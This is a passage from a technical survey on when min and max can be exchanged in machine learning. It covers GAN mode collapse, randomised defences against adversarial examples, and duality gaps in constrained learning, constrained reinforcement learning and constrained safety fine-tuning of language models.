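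They then tried a grid of starting means, with 120 random discriminators for each. The optimal discriminator succeeded from every start except those with equal means. Ordinary gradient training often failed, and unrolling with K = 5 also failed, though less often.

The failures had a cause that is missing from the reversed-order argument and can arise even when training follows the order of play. If an interval lies where the generator's output is denser than the data, the discriminator can improve its payoff by shrinking the interval, even though a better position exists. The interval then shrinks to nothing and never recovers, which Li and colleagues call discriminator collapse. Extra discriminator steps don't help, because they only take the discriminator to the same poor local maximum.

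### A symmetric rule also prevents collapse

If the reversed order were the main cause of collapse, a cure should treat the two players differently. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, found one that doesn't. Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment, adds a correction to each player's step. In a zero-sum game with one variable per player, the updates are

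x ← x − η(∂f/∂x + λC·∂f/∂y)

y ← y + η(∂f/∂y − λC·∂f/∂x),

where C is the mixed derivative and λ sets the strength of the correction. For xy, where C = 1, the correction adds −ηλx to the first update and −ηλy to the second. Both players therefore move towards the origin as they circle it, and with small enough steps they reach it.

Like GDA with equal step sizes, this rule gives the same updates for both orders, so it can't favour min-max over max-min. But in a test on a four-by-four grid of Gaussians, ordinary simultaneous training collapsed and later jumped between modes, while the adjusted rule converged to the whole distribution within 8,000 iterations.

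This is good evidence that cycling can cause collapse and that we can stop it without restoring the order of play. However, it comes from a single two-dimensional data set, and Balduzzi and colleagues chose the learning rates by inspecting the results at iteration 8,000. The result also fits Metz and colleagues' account, in which the generator and discriminator chase each other. Unrolling interrupts this cycle by letting one player look ahead, while the adjusted rule damps both players' movements.

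### Collapse can occur in the correct order

Sun, Fang and Schwing, in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (2020), give nearly the opposite explanation to Goodfellow's. They assume that the discriminator always gives its best response, so the generator minimises F as it should, and show that the generator can still get stuck in a collapsed state.

This problem does not appear in the ideal game because F is convex in the distribution p. A generator that produces only A can improve there by moving a little probability directly to B. A real generator has to change its images gradually, so on the way from A to B it produces images that resemble neither.

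Sun and colleagues consider n real images and n generated ones, with a discriminator that can be any continuous function. The original GAN loss is separable, meaning that it scores each image on its own and adds the scores. They compare it with a paired loss, which scores the difference between the discriminator's outputs on a real image and a generated one. For n = 2 and a best-responding discriminator, the losses are as follows. (Their scale is half that of the payoff above, so the lowest value is −log 2 instead of −log 4.)

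| The two generated images | Separable loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Match the two real images | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Both match the same real image | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One matches a real image, the other matches neither | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Neither matches a real image | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both generated images are copies of A. To cover B, one of them has to leave A. As soon as it does, the discriminator can classify it as fake, and the separable loss rises from −0.477 to −0.347. The loss stays at this higher value until the image reaches B, so the collapsed state is a strict local minimum. With the paired loss, the value stays at −0.347 while the image moves and drops to −0.693 when it reaches B.

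For n distinct real images, Sun and colleagues prove that the separable loss has at least nⁿ − n! bad local minima, one for each way that n generated images can copy real images with at least one repeat. That is 2 for n = 2 and nearly ten billion for n = 10. The paired loss has no bad local minima, in the sense that from any starting point some path leads to the best solution without raising the loss. Gradient training may not find that path, since it can be flat, as in the example.

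This seems to conflict with the theorem of Li and colleagues, in which an optimal discriminator was enough to prevent collapse, but the two results assume different data. Li and colleagues' normal distributions overlap, so a small shift in one of the generator's means changes F only slightly. In Sun and colleagues' model, the real images are isolated points, and an unrestricted discriminator can reject a generated image however close it is to a real one. Real discriminators are smoother than this, so the bad minima may be shallower in practice or disappear.

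Collapsed generators appear in small experiments. Sun and colleagues trained a GAN on two clusters of points, around 0 and 4. At one stage the generated points gathered near 0, the discriminator's output was about 1/3 there and 1 at 4, and the discriminator's loss was about 0.48. The theory predicts all three numbers for a collapsed generator. The GAN eventually escaped this state, but it did so about three times as fast with the paired loss.

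Sun and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance on CIFAR-10, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. The paired loss reduced the distance from 49.1 to 33.8 for a standard network. When they also limited how sharply the discriminator's output could change, both losses did much better, and the paired loss reduced the distance only from 28.1 to 27.2. The difference widened again in some narrow networks, for example to 45.2 against 31.3, and they had expected bad minima to be hardest to escape in narrow networks. The distance reflects image quality as well as variety, so the improvement may not come entirely from less collapse.

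R3GAN, a simplified GAN proposed in 2025 as a modern baseline, still uses the paired loss, combined with penalties on the discriminator's gradients. Its performance supports the paired loss as a practical choice, but the penalties also stabilise training, so we can't credit the loss alone.

### Measuring collapse

Collapse is easy to miss in a GAN's images. Metz and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with K = 0, 1, 5 and 10 and saw no obvious difference in image quality. They then searched for the random input that made each generator come closest to a given training image. The GANs with K = 10 gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and the ordinary GANs (K = 0) for less than 1%. The ordinary GANs were probably missing parts of the data.

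Collapse may not show in the payoff either. In the game with images A and B, a generator that produces only A has a payoff of −log 4 against D = 1/2, the same as at the true solution. Exploitability, which Grnarova and colleagues proposed for monitoring GANs, detects the collapse. A best-responding discriminator would raise the payoff to −0.955, and the generator could gain nothing by moving, so exploitability is 0.43, compared with 0 at the true solution.

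Positive measured exploitability doesn't prove collapse, though, because exploitability can't fall below the gap between the min-max and max-min values, which is 0.80 in the Wasserstein example with σ = 2. The measurement can also be low when training has failed, since the search for a best response may get stuck, as the shrinking intervals do in Li and colleagues' model.

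## Does the best robust classifier have to be random?

In adversarial training, the min player chooses a classifier and the max player alters its inputs. The attacker may move each input by at most a distance ε and can't change its true label. With images, ε is usually small enough that people don't notice the change. If the attacker knows the classifier, it can search for a damaging change to each input separately, so the price of committing to a classifier h is

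R(h) = the average over labelled examples of the largest error h makes within distance ε of the input.

Researchers call this number the adversarial risk of h. It is F(x) from the earlier sections, with the classifier as x. The min-max value is the lowest adversarial risk of any allowed classifier. In the max-min order, the attacker moves first.

The defender can also use a mixed strategy over classifiers. Some published theorems seem to show that a robust defender needs one, and others that it doesn't.

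### Three data points and two classifiers

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with data points on a line. Half of the points are labeled minus and are at 0. The other half are labeled plus and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier answers plus below −1/2 and minus everywhere else, and the right classifier answers plus above 1/2 and minus everywhere else. Without an attack, each gets a quarter of the points wrong.

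Moving both groups of plus examples to 0 fools both classifiers, which costs the defender 1/2. The attacker also has to decide where to send the minus examples. Moving them to −1 fools only the left classifier, and moving them to 1 fools only the right one. The total error rates are:

| | Minus examples move to −1 | Minus examples move to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right classifier | 1/2 | 1 |

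This game is matching pennies with different payoffs. If the defender commits to one classifier first, the attacker picks the move that fools it, so the min-max value is 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the classifier that this move doesn't fool, so the max-min value is 1/2. When both may randomise, each does best by choosing between its two options with equal probability, and both values become 3/4. In the earlier split of the gap, each player gains 1/4 from randomising.

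But the defender would do better with a classifier that isn't on the list. Answering minus to everything gets all the minus examples right and all the plus examples wrong, so its risk is 1/2 whatever the attacker does. The attacker can't force more than that. It can force 1/2 by moving the plus examples to 0 and leaving the minus examples there, because every classifier, random or not, then has an error rate of exactly 1/2. These two choices form a saddle point. The gap in the table therefore exists only because the defender had to use one of two bad classifiers. (The better one has a price, since its error rate without an attack is 1/2 instead of 1/4.)

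### With randomising, the order never matters

Meunier and colleagues prove that the two values are equal when the defender may use mixtures of classifiers and the attacker may split an example among several destinations. The result holds for any set of classifiers and any number of classes. They assume that the loss is bounded, nonnegative and upper semicontinuous in the input, and that closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are for images.

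The proof relies on the expected loss being linear, as in other games with mixed strategies. The possible altered data sets form a compact convex set, so the classifiers' weights can be unbounded.

The error rate's jump at a decision boundary does not make the min-max and max-min values differ here, as the jumps in the Sion–Wolfe game do, if we count a tie on the boundary as an error. For a network with continuous outputs, the inputs it gets wrong then form a closed set, so the loss is upper semicontinuous. Under these assumptions a best attack always exists, but a best mixture may not, so the theorem guarantees only that mixtures can come as close to the common value as we like.

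If the loss were convex in the classifier's parameters, randomising would be unnecessary. Meunier and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because earlier work showed that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the error rate under attack.

### When a mixture beats its members

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out exactly how much a mixture gains. For each example, they compare two probabilities. One is the chance of drawing a classifier that some attack can fool. The other is the highest chance that a single altered input fools the drawn classifier. They call the difference the matching penny gap, and prove that

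risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

In the three-point game with equal probabilities, each classifier is vulnerable on the minus examples, but one move fools only half of the mixture, so the matching penny gap on those examples is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. On the plus examples the gap is 0, because moving them to the point 0 fools both classifiers. The average gap over all the data is 1/4, so the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

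Randomising helps if and only if some mixture's average matching penny gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and the best single classifier's risk. Adding a weak classifier can therefore help if it fails under different attacks from the others. If all the decision boundaries are parallel, one attack fools every vulnerable classifier at once, so randomising doesn't help.

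At the other extreme, the set contains every classifier whose straight boundary just touches the edge of the attacker's range around a single example. Each classifier has a risk of 1 because it misclassifies the point where its boundary touches the range. No two classifiers misclassify the same point, so choosing the boundary's direction uniformly at random brings the risk to 0. Again, a simpler classifier outside the set, one that always gives the example's label, would do as well.

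### With two classes, a threshold can replace the coin

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that in every two-class problem, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is no higher. Let p(t) be the probability that the random classifier labels input t as plus. Each number α between 0 and 1 then defines a deterministic classifier that labels t as plus exactly when p(t) > α.

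To fool the random classifier on a minus example, the attacker moves it to where p is highest. That move is also the best one against the threshold classifier, whatever α is. On a plus example, the attacker moves to where p is lowest, and again this is best against every α. Since the attacker gains nothing from knowing α, the average risk of the threshold classifiers over all α equals the risk of the random classifier. At least one α must do no worse than the average. (If p is neither continuous nor limited to finitely many values, the average may be lower than the random classifier's risk, which only helps.)

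For the equal mixture of the left and right classifiers, p is 1/2 outside the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, and 0 inside it. If α is below 1/2, the threshold classifier answers plus on both sides and has a risk of 1. If α is 1/2 or more, it always answers minus and has a risk of 1/2. The average over α is 3/4, which equals the mixture's risk, so the classifier that always answers minus is better than the mixture.

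Thresholding a mixture of networks gives a weighted vote between them. With M equally weighted networks, there are only M distinct thresholds to try. If the defence adds random noise to the input, the threshold version is a form of randomised smoothing, an existing method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and reports the most common answer. The deterministic classifier produced by thresholding may be outside the original set, as it was in the three-point game, so a defender limited to one small network could still gain by randomising.

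### A formula for the best possible risk

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, study two-class problems, allowing any measurable decision region and using the error rate itself as the loss. When inputs are lists of d real numbers, they prove that the min-max and max-min values are equal and that a saddle point exists with a deterministic classifier. In more general spaces where every two points have a midpoint, the values are still equal, but a best decision region may not exist and the equilibrium may be only approximate.

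Their proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. When both classes are equally common, the lowest adversarial risk is

½(1 − D),

where D comes from pairing each minus example with a plus example. Among all ways of pairing them, choose the one with the fewest pairs more than 2ε apart. D is the share of such pairs.

If a pair is at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both examples to their midpoint. A classifier has to give them the same answer there, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Because this attack doesn't depend on the classifier, the attacker is no worse off moving first. The harder part of the theorem to prove is that some decision region makes no more errors than this attack forces.

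In the three-point game, ε is 1 and every pair is 1 apart, so D = 0 and the best risk is 1/2. If the attacker could move examples by only 0.4, every pair would be more than 0.8 apart, so D would be 1 and the best risk would be 0. A classifier with boundaries at −1/2 and 1/2 would achieve that risk.

### An attacker that pays for its moves

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves what looks like the opposite result, that the game has no saddle point if neither player randomises. It also studies two classes, its classifiers are the signs of continuous functions, and every input can occur with either label. But the attacker's objective includes a penalty, equal to a constant λ between 0 and 1 times either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance it moves them.

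With this penalty, the attacker moves only the inputs that it can push across the decision boundary. This removes the plus examples from a strip of width ε on the plus side of the boundary. The few minus examples in the strip are now the majority, so the defender does better by answering minus there. That changes the boundary the attack was designed for.

Pinot and colleagues point out that a saddle point can exist without the penalty. Suppose each class follows a bell curve, and the attacker shifts every example as far as possible towards the boundary, even those that cannot cross it. The old boundary is still the best one because both curves move inwards together. Any penalty on moving makes the attacker give up the useless moves, and the classifier then has a reason to change. Pydi and Jog explain the disagreement between the two theorems in the same way.

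The three-point game shows the effect, although it doesn't meet the condition that every input can have either label. Suppose we subtract from the error rate a penalty of 0.1 times the share of examples the attacker moves. Against the classifier that always answers minus, the attacker no longer moves the plus examples, since they are already misclassified. The defender could then switch to a classifier that gets all three points right, so the old saddle point is gone. The min-max value is still 1/2. If the attacker goes first, the best it can do is move the plus examples to 0, which forces an error rate of 1/2 and incurs a penalty of 0.05, so the max-min value is 0.45.

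A random defender can close this gap by answering minus to everything with probability 0.9 and otherwise using the classifier that gets all three points right. Moving any example then raises the chance of an error by 0.1 but also incurs a penalty of 0.1, so the attacker gains nothing. The payoff is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. Randomising helps here even though the defender can choose any decision region. The threshold argument fails because a move can justify its penalty against one α but not against another.

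Min-max and max-min can be equal without a saddle point, as they are for eˣ. The missing saddle point in Pinot and colleagues' game therefore doesn't by itself prove their conclusion that min-max is always strictly larger than max-min there. Their other theorem is better evidence for randomising. It shows that any deterministic classifier improves if the defender mixes it, in suitable proportions, with the best response to the optimal attack against it.

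### With three classes, randomising can help again

Suppose three examples with three different labels sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker can move each of them by up to 0.55. The attacker can bring any two of them to the same point, but not all three, because the centre is 0.577 from each corner.

A deterministic classifier gives one answer at each meeting place, so it can protect at most one of the three examples, and its risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can choose each of the two possible labels with probability 1/2 at each meeting place. It classifies each example correctly at least half the time, so its risk is 1/2. The attacker can force a risk of 1/2 without seeing the classifier by sending each example to one of its two meeting places at random.

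The advantage of a random classifier depends on ε. When ε is below 0.5, an adversary cannot move any two examples to the same point, so a deterministic classifier can avoid all errors. From 0.577 upwards, the adversary can move all three examples to the centre, where even a random answer is wrong two times in three.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study problems like this for data concentrated on separate points. They treat the defender's task as set packing, which means choosing as many items as possible with no two in conflict. They find three conditions the data must meet for randomising to help, and construct several data distributions where randomising significantly reduces the lowest achievable risk.

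Packing gives another view of the two-class result. A deterministic classifier either protects an example or doesn't, while a random one can protect it with probability 1/2. In the triangle, a random classifier can protect each of the three examples with probability 1/2, for an expected total of 3/2, while a deterministic one can protect only one. With two classes, conflicts only link a minus example to a plus example, so a triangle of conflicts can't occur. A classical theorem about such networks shows that protecting examples with fractional probabilities then never gives a higher total than the best deterministic choice.

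The theorems therefore cover different games:

| Work | Classes | Defender's options | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | two | signs of continuous functions | pays for moves | no saddle point without randomising |
| Meunier and colleagues | any number | mixtures from any set | moves are free | equal values |
| Pydi and Jog | two | any decision region | moves are free | equal values without a random classifier |
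| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2023 | two | any random classifier | moves are free | some threshold does at least as well |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2025 | more than two | random or deterministic | moves are free | randomising can help |

### Losses other than the error rate

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −log v, where v is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is convex in v, so the defender can average the probabilities of several networks and doesn't need to draw one at random. In the triangle, a network can output 1/2 for each of two labels wherever two examples can meet, which keeps its loss to at most log 2, about 0.693, on every example. But if it must choose one label by a fixed rule, it becomes a deterministic classifier, with an error rate of at least 2/3 under attack.

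*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the optimal-transport results to any number of classes and to general convex losses, including cross-entropy. One of its formulas describes the problem from the attacker's side. This formula was already known for the error rate. In that case, the attacker moves the classes so that they overlap as much as possible, and we find the smallest distribution of mass that covers each altered class. The lowest risk is 1 minus that mass. In the triangle, the attacker sends half of each class, or 1/6 of the data, to each of two meeting places. A mass of 1/6 at each of the three meeting places covers every class, so the total mass is 1/2 and the risk is 1/2. For cross-entropy, a penalty replaces the requirement that the mass cover every class.

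For a finite data set, their other formula is a convex problem with finitely many variables, although training the network is not convex. Its solution is a lower bound on the adversarial loss of any network, of any architecture, on that data. Without a formula for cross-entropy, one could still get a lower bound by combining the inequality −log v ≥ 1 − v with the known bound for the error rate. In the triangle this gives 0.5, whereas the true minimum is 0.693. The convex problem has a constraint for every group of classes whose examples might meet, so the number of constraints grows quickly with the number of classes. Considering only small groups still gives a valid, though possibly weaker, lower bound.

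### Early experiments with random mixtures

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10 in 2020. They trained the first network with standard adversarial training and the second on altered images that fooled the first. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Under an attack that took both networks into account, its accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.83.

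These numbers should have raised suspicion, because an attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the single one, it is right 42% of the time under this attack, and the mixture's accuracy can't be above 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.536, even if the second network never makes a mistake. With another attack in the same experiments, this limit is 0.48, but the reported accuracy was 0.53. The attacks on the mixture were therefore weaker than an attack on one of its members. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a stronger attack on such mixtures and found them less robust than the first measurements suggested.

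Meunier and colleagues reported a much smaller gain in 2021. They trained up to four networks on CIFAR-10, alternately updating the networks against attacks on the whole mixture and updating the probability of choosing each network. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each setting and say it is difficult to draw precise conclusions.

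CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorems don't rule out a real benefit from randomising. But these experiments are weak evidence for one, and finding the best attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard.

### What this means for training and testing

Standard adversarial training uses one deterministic network. Before each update it searches for an attack on the current weights, like the max-oracle method, and Danskin's theorem justifies the update if the search finds the unique best attack. Pinot and colleagues argue that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, because a new optimal attack always exists after the classifier has adapted to the old one. This is a serious problem for a defender who trains against one attack and stops, but it matters less for standard training, which repeats the search at every step and so aims directly for the lowest adversarial risk. A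 lowest-risk classifier can exist without a saddle point. A defender who doesn't randomise misses only the reduction in risk that randomising would bring, which is zero in a two-class problem with free moves and a flexible enough network.

Testing a defence against an attack fixed in advance is much less reliable. In the three-point game, an attack designed for the left classifier moves the minus examples to −1 and the plus examples at −1 to 0. It leaves the plus examples at 1 alone because the left classifier already gets them wrong. Under this attack, the right classifier has an error rate of 1/4, the same as with no attack, but an attack designed for the right classifier would raise its error rate to 1.

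Even the best possible fixed attack can fail to reveal that a classifier is weak. When every classifier is available and the attacker moves first, the best attack is to put all the examples at 0. Every classifier then has an error rate of 1/2, including the left and right ones, whose adversarial risk is 1. The min-max and max-min values are equal here, but they give only the adversarial risk of the best classifier. For any other classifier, a fixed attack gives a lower bound on adversarial risk, so it can show that a defence is weak but not that it is robust.

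For a random defence, the tester must also decide how many attempts the attacker gets. The theorems above concern the average error on a single attempt. If the attacker can submit the same altered input several times and needs only one error, randomness can hurt the defender. In the three-point game, the equal mixture misclassifies a minus example at 1 half the time. In three attempts it errs at least once with probability 7/8, which raises the overall risk from 3/4 to 15/16. The classifier that always answers minus gives the same answer every time, so its risk stays at 1/2.

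## When may a training method exchange min and max?

Some training methods swap min and max because the swapped problem is easier to solve. For example, its inner problem may have a closed-form solution or reduce to ordinary training. Equal min-max and max-min values only partly justify the swap. In the earlier game xy on [−1, 1], a best response to the max player's best first move can still be a bad first move for the min player. We therefore also need to show that the model trained this way solves the original problem.

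### A constraint as a game

Suppose x must make a loss ℓ(x) small while another quantity c(x), such as a chatbot's rate of harmful answers, stays at or below a limit b. The usual tool is the Lagrangian,

L(x, λ) = ℓ(x) + λ(c(x) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The min player chooses x. For each constraint, the max player chooses a multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty for each unit of violation.

If the min player goes first and picks an x that violates the constraint, the max player can make the payoff arbitrarily large by raising λ. If x satisfies the constraint, the term containing λ can't be positive, so the max player does best with λ = 0 and the payoff is ℓ(x). The min-max problem is therefore the same as minimizing ℓ(x) subject to the constraint.

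If the max player goes first, λ is fixed and the min player solves an ordinary training problem with a penalty. Let G(λ) be the lowest payoff the min player can reach. The max-min problem, also called the dual problem, is to find the λ that maximizes G(λ). Its value is never above the constrained optimum, and the difference is the duality gap.

The dual problem has only one variable per constraint, and G is concave however irregular ℓ and c are, because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in λ. A method called dual ascent trains the model at the current λ and then updates

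λ ← max(0, λ + η(c(x) − b)),

so the fine rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

Exchanging min and max can change the value of even a tiny problem. Suppose −x is to be minimised, where x is 0 or 1 and must be at most 1/2. Only x = 0 meets the limit, so the optimum is 0. The Lagrangian is −λ/2 at x = 0 and λ/2 − 1 at x = 1. The dual function G(λ) is the smaller of the two. Its maximum is −1/2, at λ = 1, so the gap is 1/2.

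The dual value is the answer to a different problem, in which x may be random and has to meet the limit only on average. Choosing x = 1 with probability 1/2 then gives an average loss of −1/2. Since a second mover gains nothing by randomising, G is the same in both problems, and so is the dual value.

At λ = 1 the two choices tie, and one of them breaks the constraint. The only best response is x = 1 for any smaller λ and x = 0 for any larger λ. Dual ascent with small steps therefore ends up switching between the two, and about half the models it produces break the constraint.

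### Many copies shrink the gap

Averaging n copies of this problem gives a new one, which is to minimise −(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n subject to (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n ≤ 1/2, with every xᵢ still 0 or 1. The dual value stays at −1/2. If n is even, half the xᵢ can equal 1, so the optimum is also −1/2 and the gap is 0. If n is odd, only (n − 1)/2 of them can equal 1, so the gap is 1/(2n), or about 0.005 for n = 101.

A graph of the optimum against the limit b shows why. With one copy, the optimum is 0 for b below 1 and then drops to −1. With n copies, the graph is a staircase with n small steps. The dual replaces the graph with the highest convex curve that stays on or below it, here the straight line from 0 down to −1. The gap is the height of the staircase above this line at the chosen limit, and a staircase with smaller steps stays closer to the line.

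The Shapley–Folkman lemma, which Ross Starr published in 1969, extends this to other problems. Suppose the loss and m constraints are averages over n separate parts, each with its own set of choices. The best random solution might randomise in every part, but the lemma guarantees an equally good one that randomises in at most m + 1 of them. Suppose too that we can always replace a part's random choice with a definite one that uses no more of any constraint and raises that part's loss by at most ρ. Then

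duality gap ≤ (m + 1)ρ/n.

Jean-Pierre Aubin and Ivar Ekeland derived bounds of this kind in 1976. In the example, m is 1 and replacing a random xᵢ with 0 worsens its term by at most 1, so the bound is 2/n. The true gap is at most a quarter of that, partly because only one copy needs a random xᵢ.

### Why constrained reinforcement learning has no gap

In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy must maximize its total of one reward while keeping its totals of other rewards above required levels. The policy is now the max player, and the min player chooses the multipliers. The constrained problem is therefore the max-min problem, and its dual, the min-max problem, can overestimate the optimum but never underestimate it.

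Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the two values are equal if the rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds every required level. The second requirement, Slater's condition, guarantees that a best finite multiplier exists. Minimising −x subject to x² ≤ 0 fails this condition because no x satisfies x² < 0, and G(λ) approaches the optimum of 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

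As in Markov games, the total reward is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, though not concave in the policy itself. Let P(ξ) be the best total of the main reward when every required level rises by ξ, and take the best policies for two values of ξ. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some third policy has the average of the two policies' measures. This third policy earns the average of the two main totals and meets the average of the two sets of requirements. P is therefore concave, so its graph has no steps or dents where the dual value would exceed P.

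A multiplier only changes the weights on the rewards. Unlike the opponent in a Markov game, it doesn't affect which occupancy measures the policy can reach.

Paternain and colleagues tested the theorem on a grid where an agent can reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer one over a safe bridge. The agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step per update of λ, the gap fell more slowly and only to near zero. They also forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares as one. Coarser groups produced a larger gap, and with very coarse groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

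Even when the min-max and max-min values are equal, the policy can be hard to find. The ideal agent in a task like this would use its full 1% allowance by crossing the unsafe bridge once in a hundred trips. At the best multiplier the two routes tie, as x = 0 and x = 1 did, so an algorithm that returns a single best route would cross the unsafe bridge always or never. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example where no fixed weighting of the rewards singles out the desired policy. It feeds λ to the policy as an extra input and keeps updating λ after training. In the example with x in {0, 1}, the choices would then alternate and meet the limit on average over time.

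### What a limited model adds

The theorem covers every possible policy, whereas a network of fixed size can represent only some of them. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, bound the resulting gap for supervised learning. Let ν measure how well the network covers the averages of the functions it can represent, so that some setting of the weights comes within ν of any such average. If the losses change at a rate of at most M with the network's output, then

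constrained optimum − (1 + ‖μ‖₁)Mν ≤ dual value ≤ constrained optimum,

where ‖μ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly stricter version of the problem. Harder constraints have larger multipliers and allow a larger gap. The bound also needs some network to meet the constraints with a margin of more than Mν.

The n copies are a good check on the bound. Their average can be any multiple of 1/n from 0 to 1, so every number in that range is within ν = 1/(2n) of an available value. M and the multiplier are both 1, so the bound is 1/n for n ≥ 2. The true gap for odd n is 1/(2n), half the bound.

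In this approach, as in the limited-capacity theorem for GANs, a richer network helps because its model space is closer to convex. But Chamon and colleagues also prove that the gap over functions can be zero when the losses are not convex, as with an error rate. They require a finite number of classes, no single data point with positive probability within a class, and a set of functions that lets one function be used on some inputs and another on the rest. A classifier that may answer "yes" to at most half of its inputs can then answer "yes" to exactly half, because each input is like one of infinitely many copies. If all the data sat on a single input, the original gap of 1/2 could return.

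### A small gap does not give a model that meets the constraint

In the earlier example with n copies, the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, is −x̄ + (x̄ − 1/2) = −1/2, where x̄ is the average of the copies. Since this value doesn't depend on x̄, every choice is a best response, including the one where all copies choose 1 and exceed the limit by 1/2. As n grows, the gap between the min-max and max-min values shrinks to zero, but the worst violation among the best responses stays at 1/2.

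A curved loss fixes this. With −x̄ + x̄²/2 instead of −x̄, the optimal multiplier is 1/2 and the best responses are the available averages closest to 1/2. For even n, the best response is exactly 1/2. For odd n, it may overshoot by 1/(2n), which shrinks as n grows.

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) proves a general version. If the main loss is strongly convex in the network's outputs and some regularity conditions hold, every best response to the optimal multipliers has constraint values within a constant times √ν of those of the ideal solution. Because of the square root, this bound shrinks more slowly than the bound on the gap. Cutting ν by a factor of 100 cuts the gap bound by a factor of about 100 but the constraint error bound by a factor of only about 10.

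Their experiment used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. The network's predictions had to stay nearly the same if a person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network still violated at least one constraint in 85% of the plotted training iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually have produced a network that failed a requirement. Richer networks had smaller violations, by up to a factor of ten. The final network did about as well on accuracy and the constraints as drawing a network at random from the training run for each prediction. This is encouraging because the older guarantees needed the random draw, which requires storing many networks.

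### Constrained alignment of language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model to raise its score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They subtract from this score β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from a reference model's. A constrained version adds a limit τ on the answers' average harm score, which comes from a second network.

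Over all possible distributions, this is a concave problem with a linear constraint. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) therefore proves that there is no duality gap if some distribution meets the constraint with room to spare. The best response to a given λ also has a formula:

π_λ(answer) is proportional to π_ref(answer) × exp((reward − λ × cost)/β).

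With this formula, one can write out the dual function, find the best λ using the reference model's answers, and fine-tune only once. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same structure to steer a model as it answers. It shows that the slope of the dual function is the allowed cost minus the expected cost under π_λ, so when the best λ is positive, the expected cost equals the allowed cost.

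The KL penalty supplies the curvature that was missing from −x̄. Suppose the reference model gives a useful but risky answer (reward 1, cost 1) and a safe but useless one (reward 0, cost 0) equally often, and the average cost may be at most 0.2. The best multiplier λ is 1.69 when β = 0.5 and 1.14 when β = 0.1, and in both cases the unique best response gives the risky answer 20% of the time. If λ is too low by 0.1, that share rises to 23% with β = 0.5 and to 40% with β = 0.1. A weak penalty leaves the exchange valid but makes the result sensitive to small errors in λ.

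A one-shot method also assumes that fine-tuning will reach π_λ. A real network may not reach it, and the multiplier that suited the ideal distribution may then be wrong for the network. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) instead alternates between fine-tuning at the current λ and correcting λ based on the fine-tuned model's behavior. Its bounds have the same form as those for supervised learning. The dual value over weights is within order ν of the optimum over distributions, and the constraint error is of order √ν. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to turn questions into database queries, likewise proves that the gap depends mainly on ν and is zero when ν = 0, even though the problem is non-convex in the weights.

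Fine-tuning to completion for every value of λ takes a lot of compute, so many methods update the model and the multipliers together. These joint updates can circle the solution, as GDA does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) damps the circling with optimistic updates, which use the latest change in the slopes to estimate the next one. For models with limited weights, it proves that the final model, not just an average over training, reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum.

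All these constraints apply to averages. A model with an average harm rate of 1% could give a harmful answer to every prompt in a group that makes up 1% of cases, and none of the theorems rule this out. A developer who wants to prevent it needs a different constraint, such as one for each type of prompt.

### Worst-case constraints bring the gap back

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that constrained reinforcement learning can have a duality gap when the policy must perform well and meet its constraints in the worst of several possible environments (*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*).

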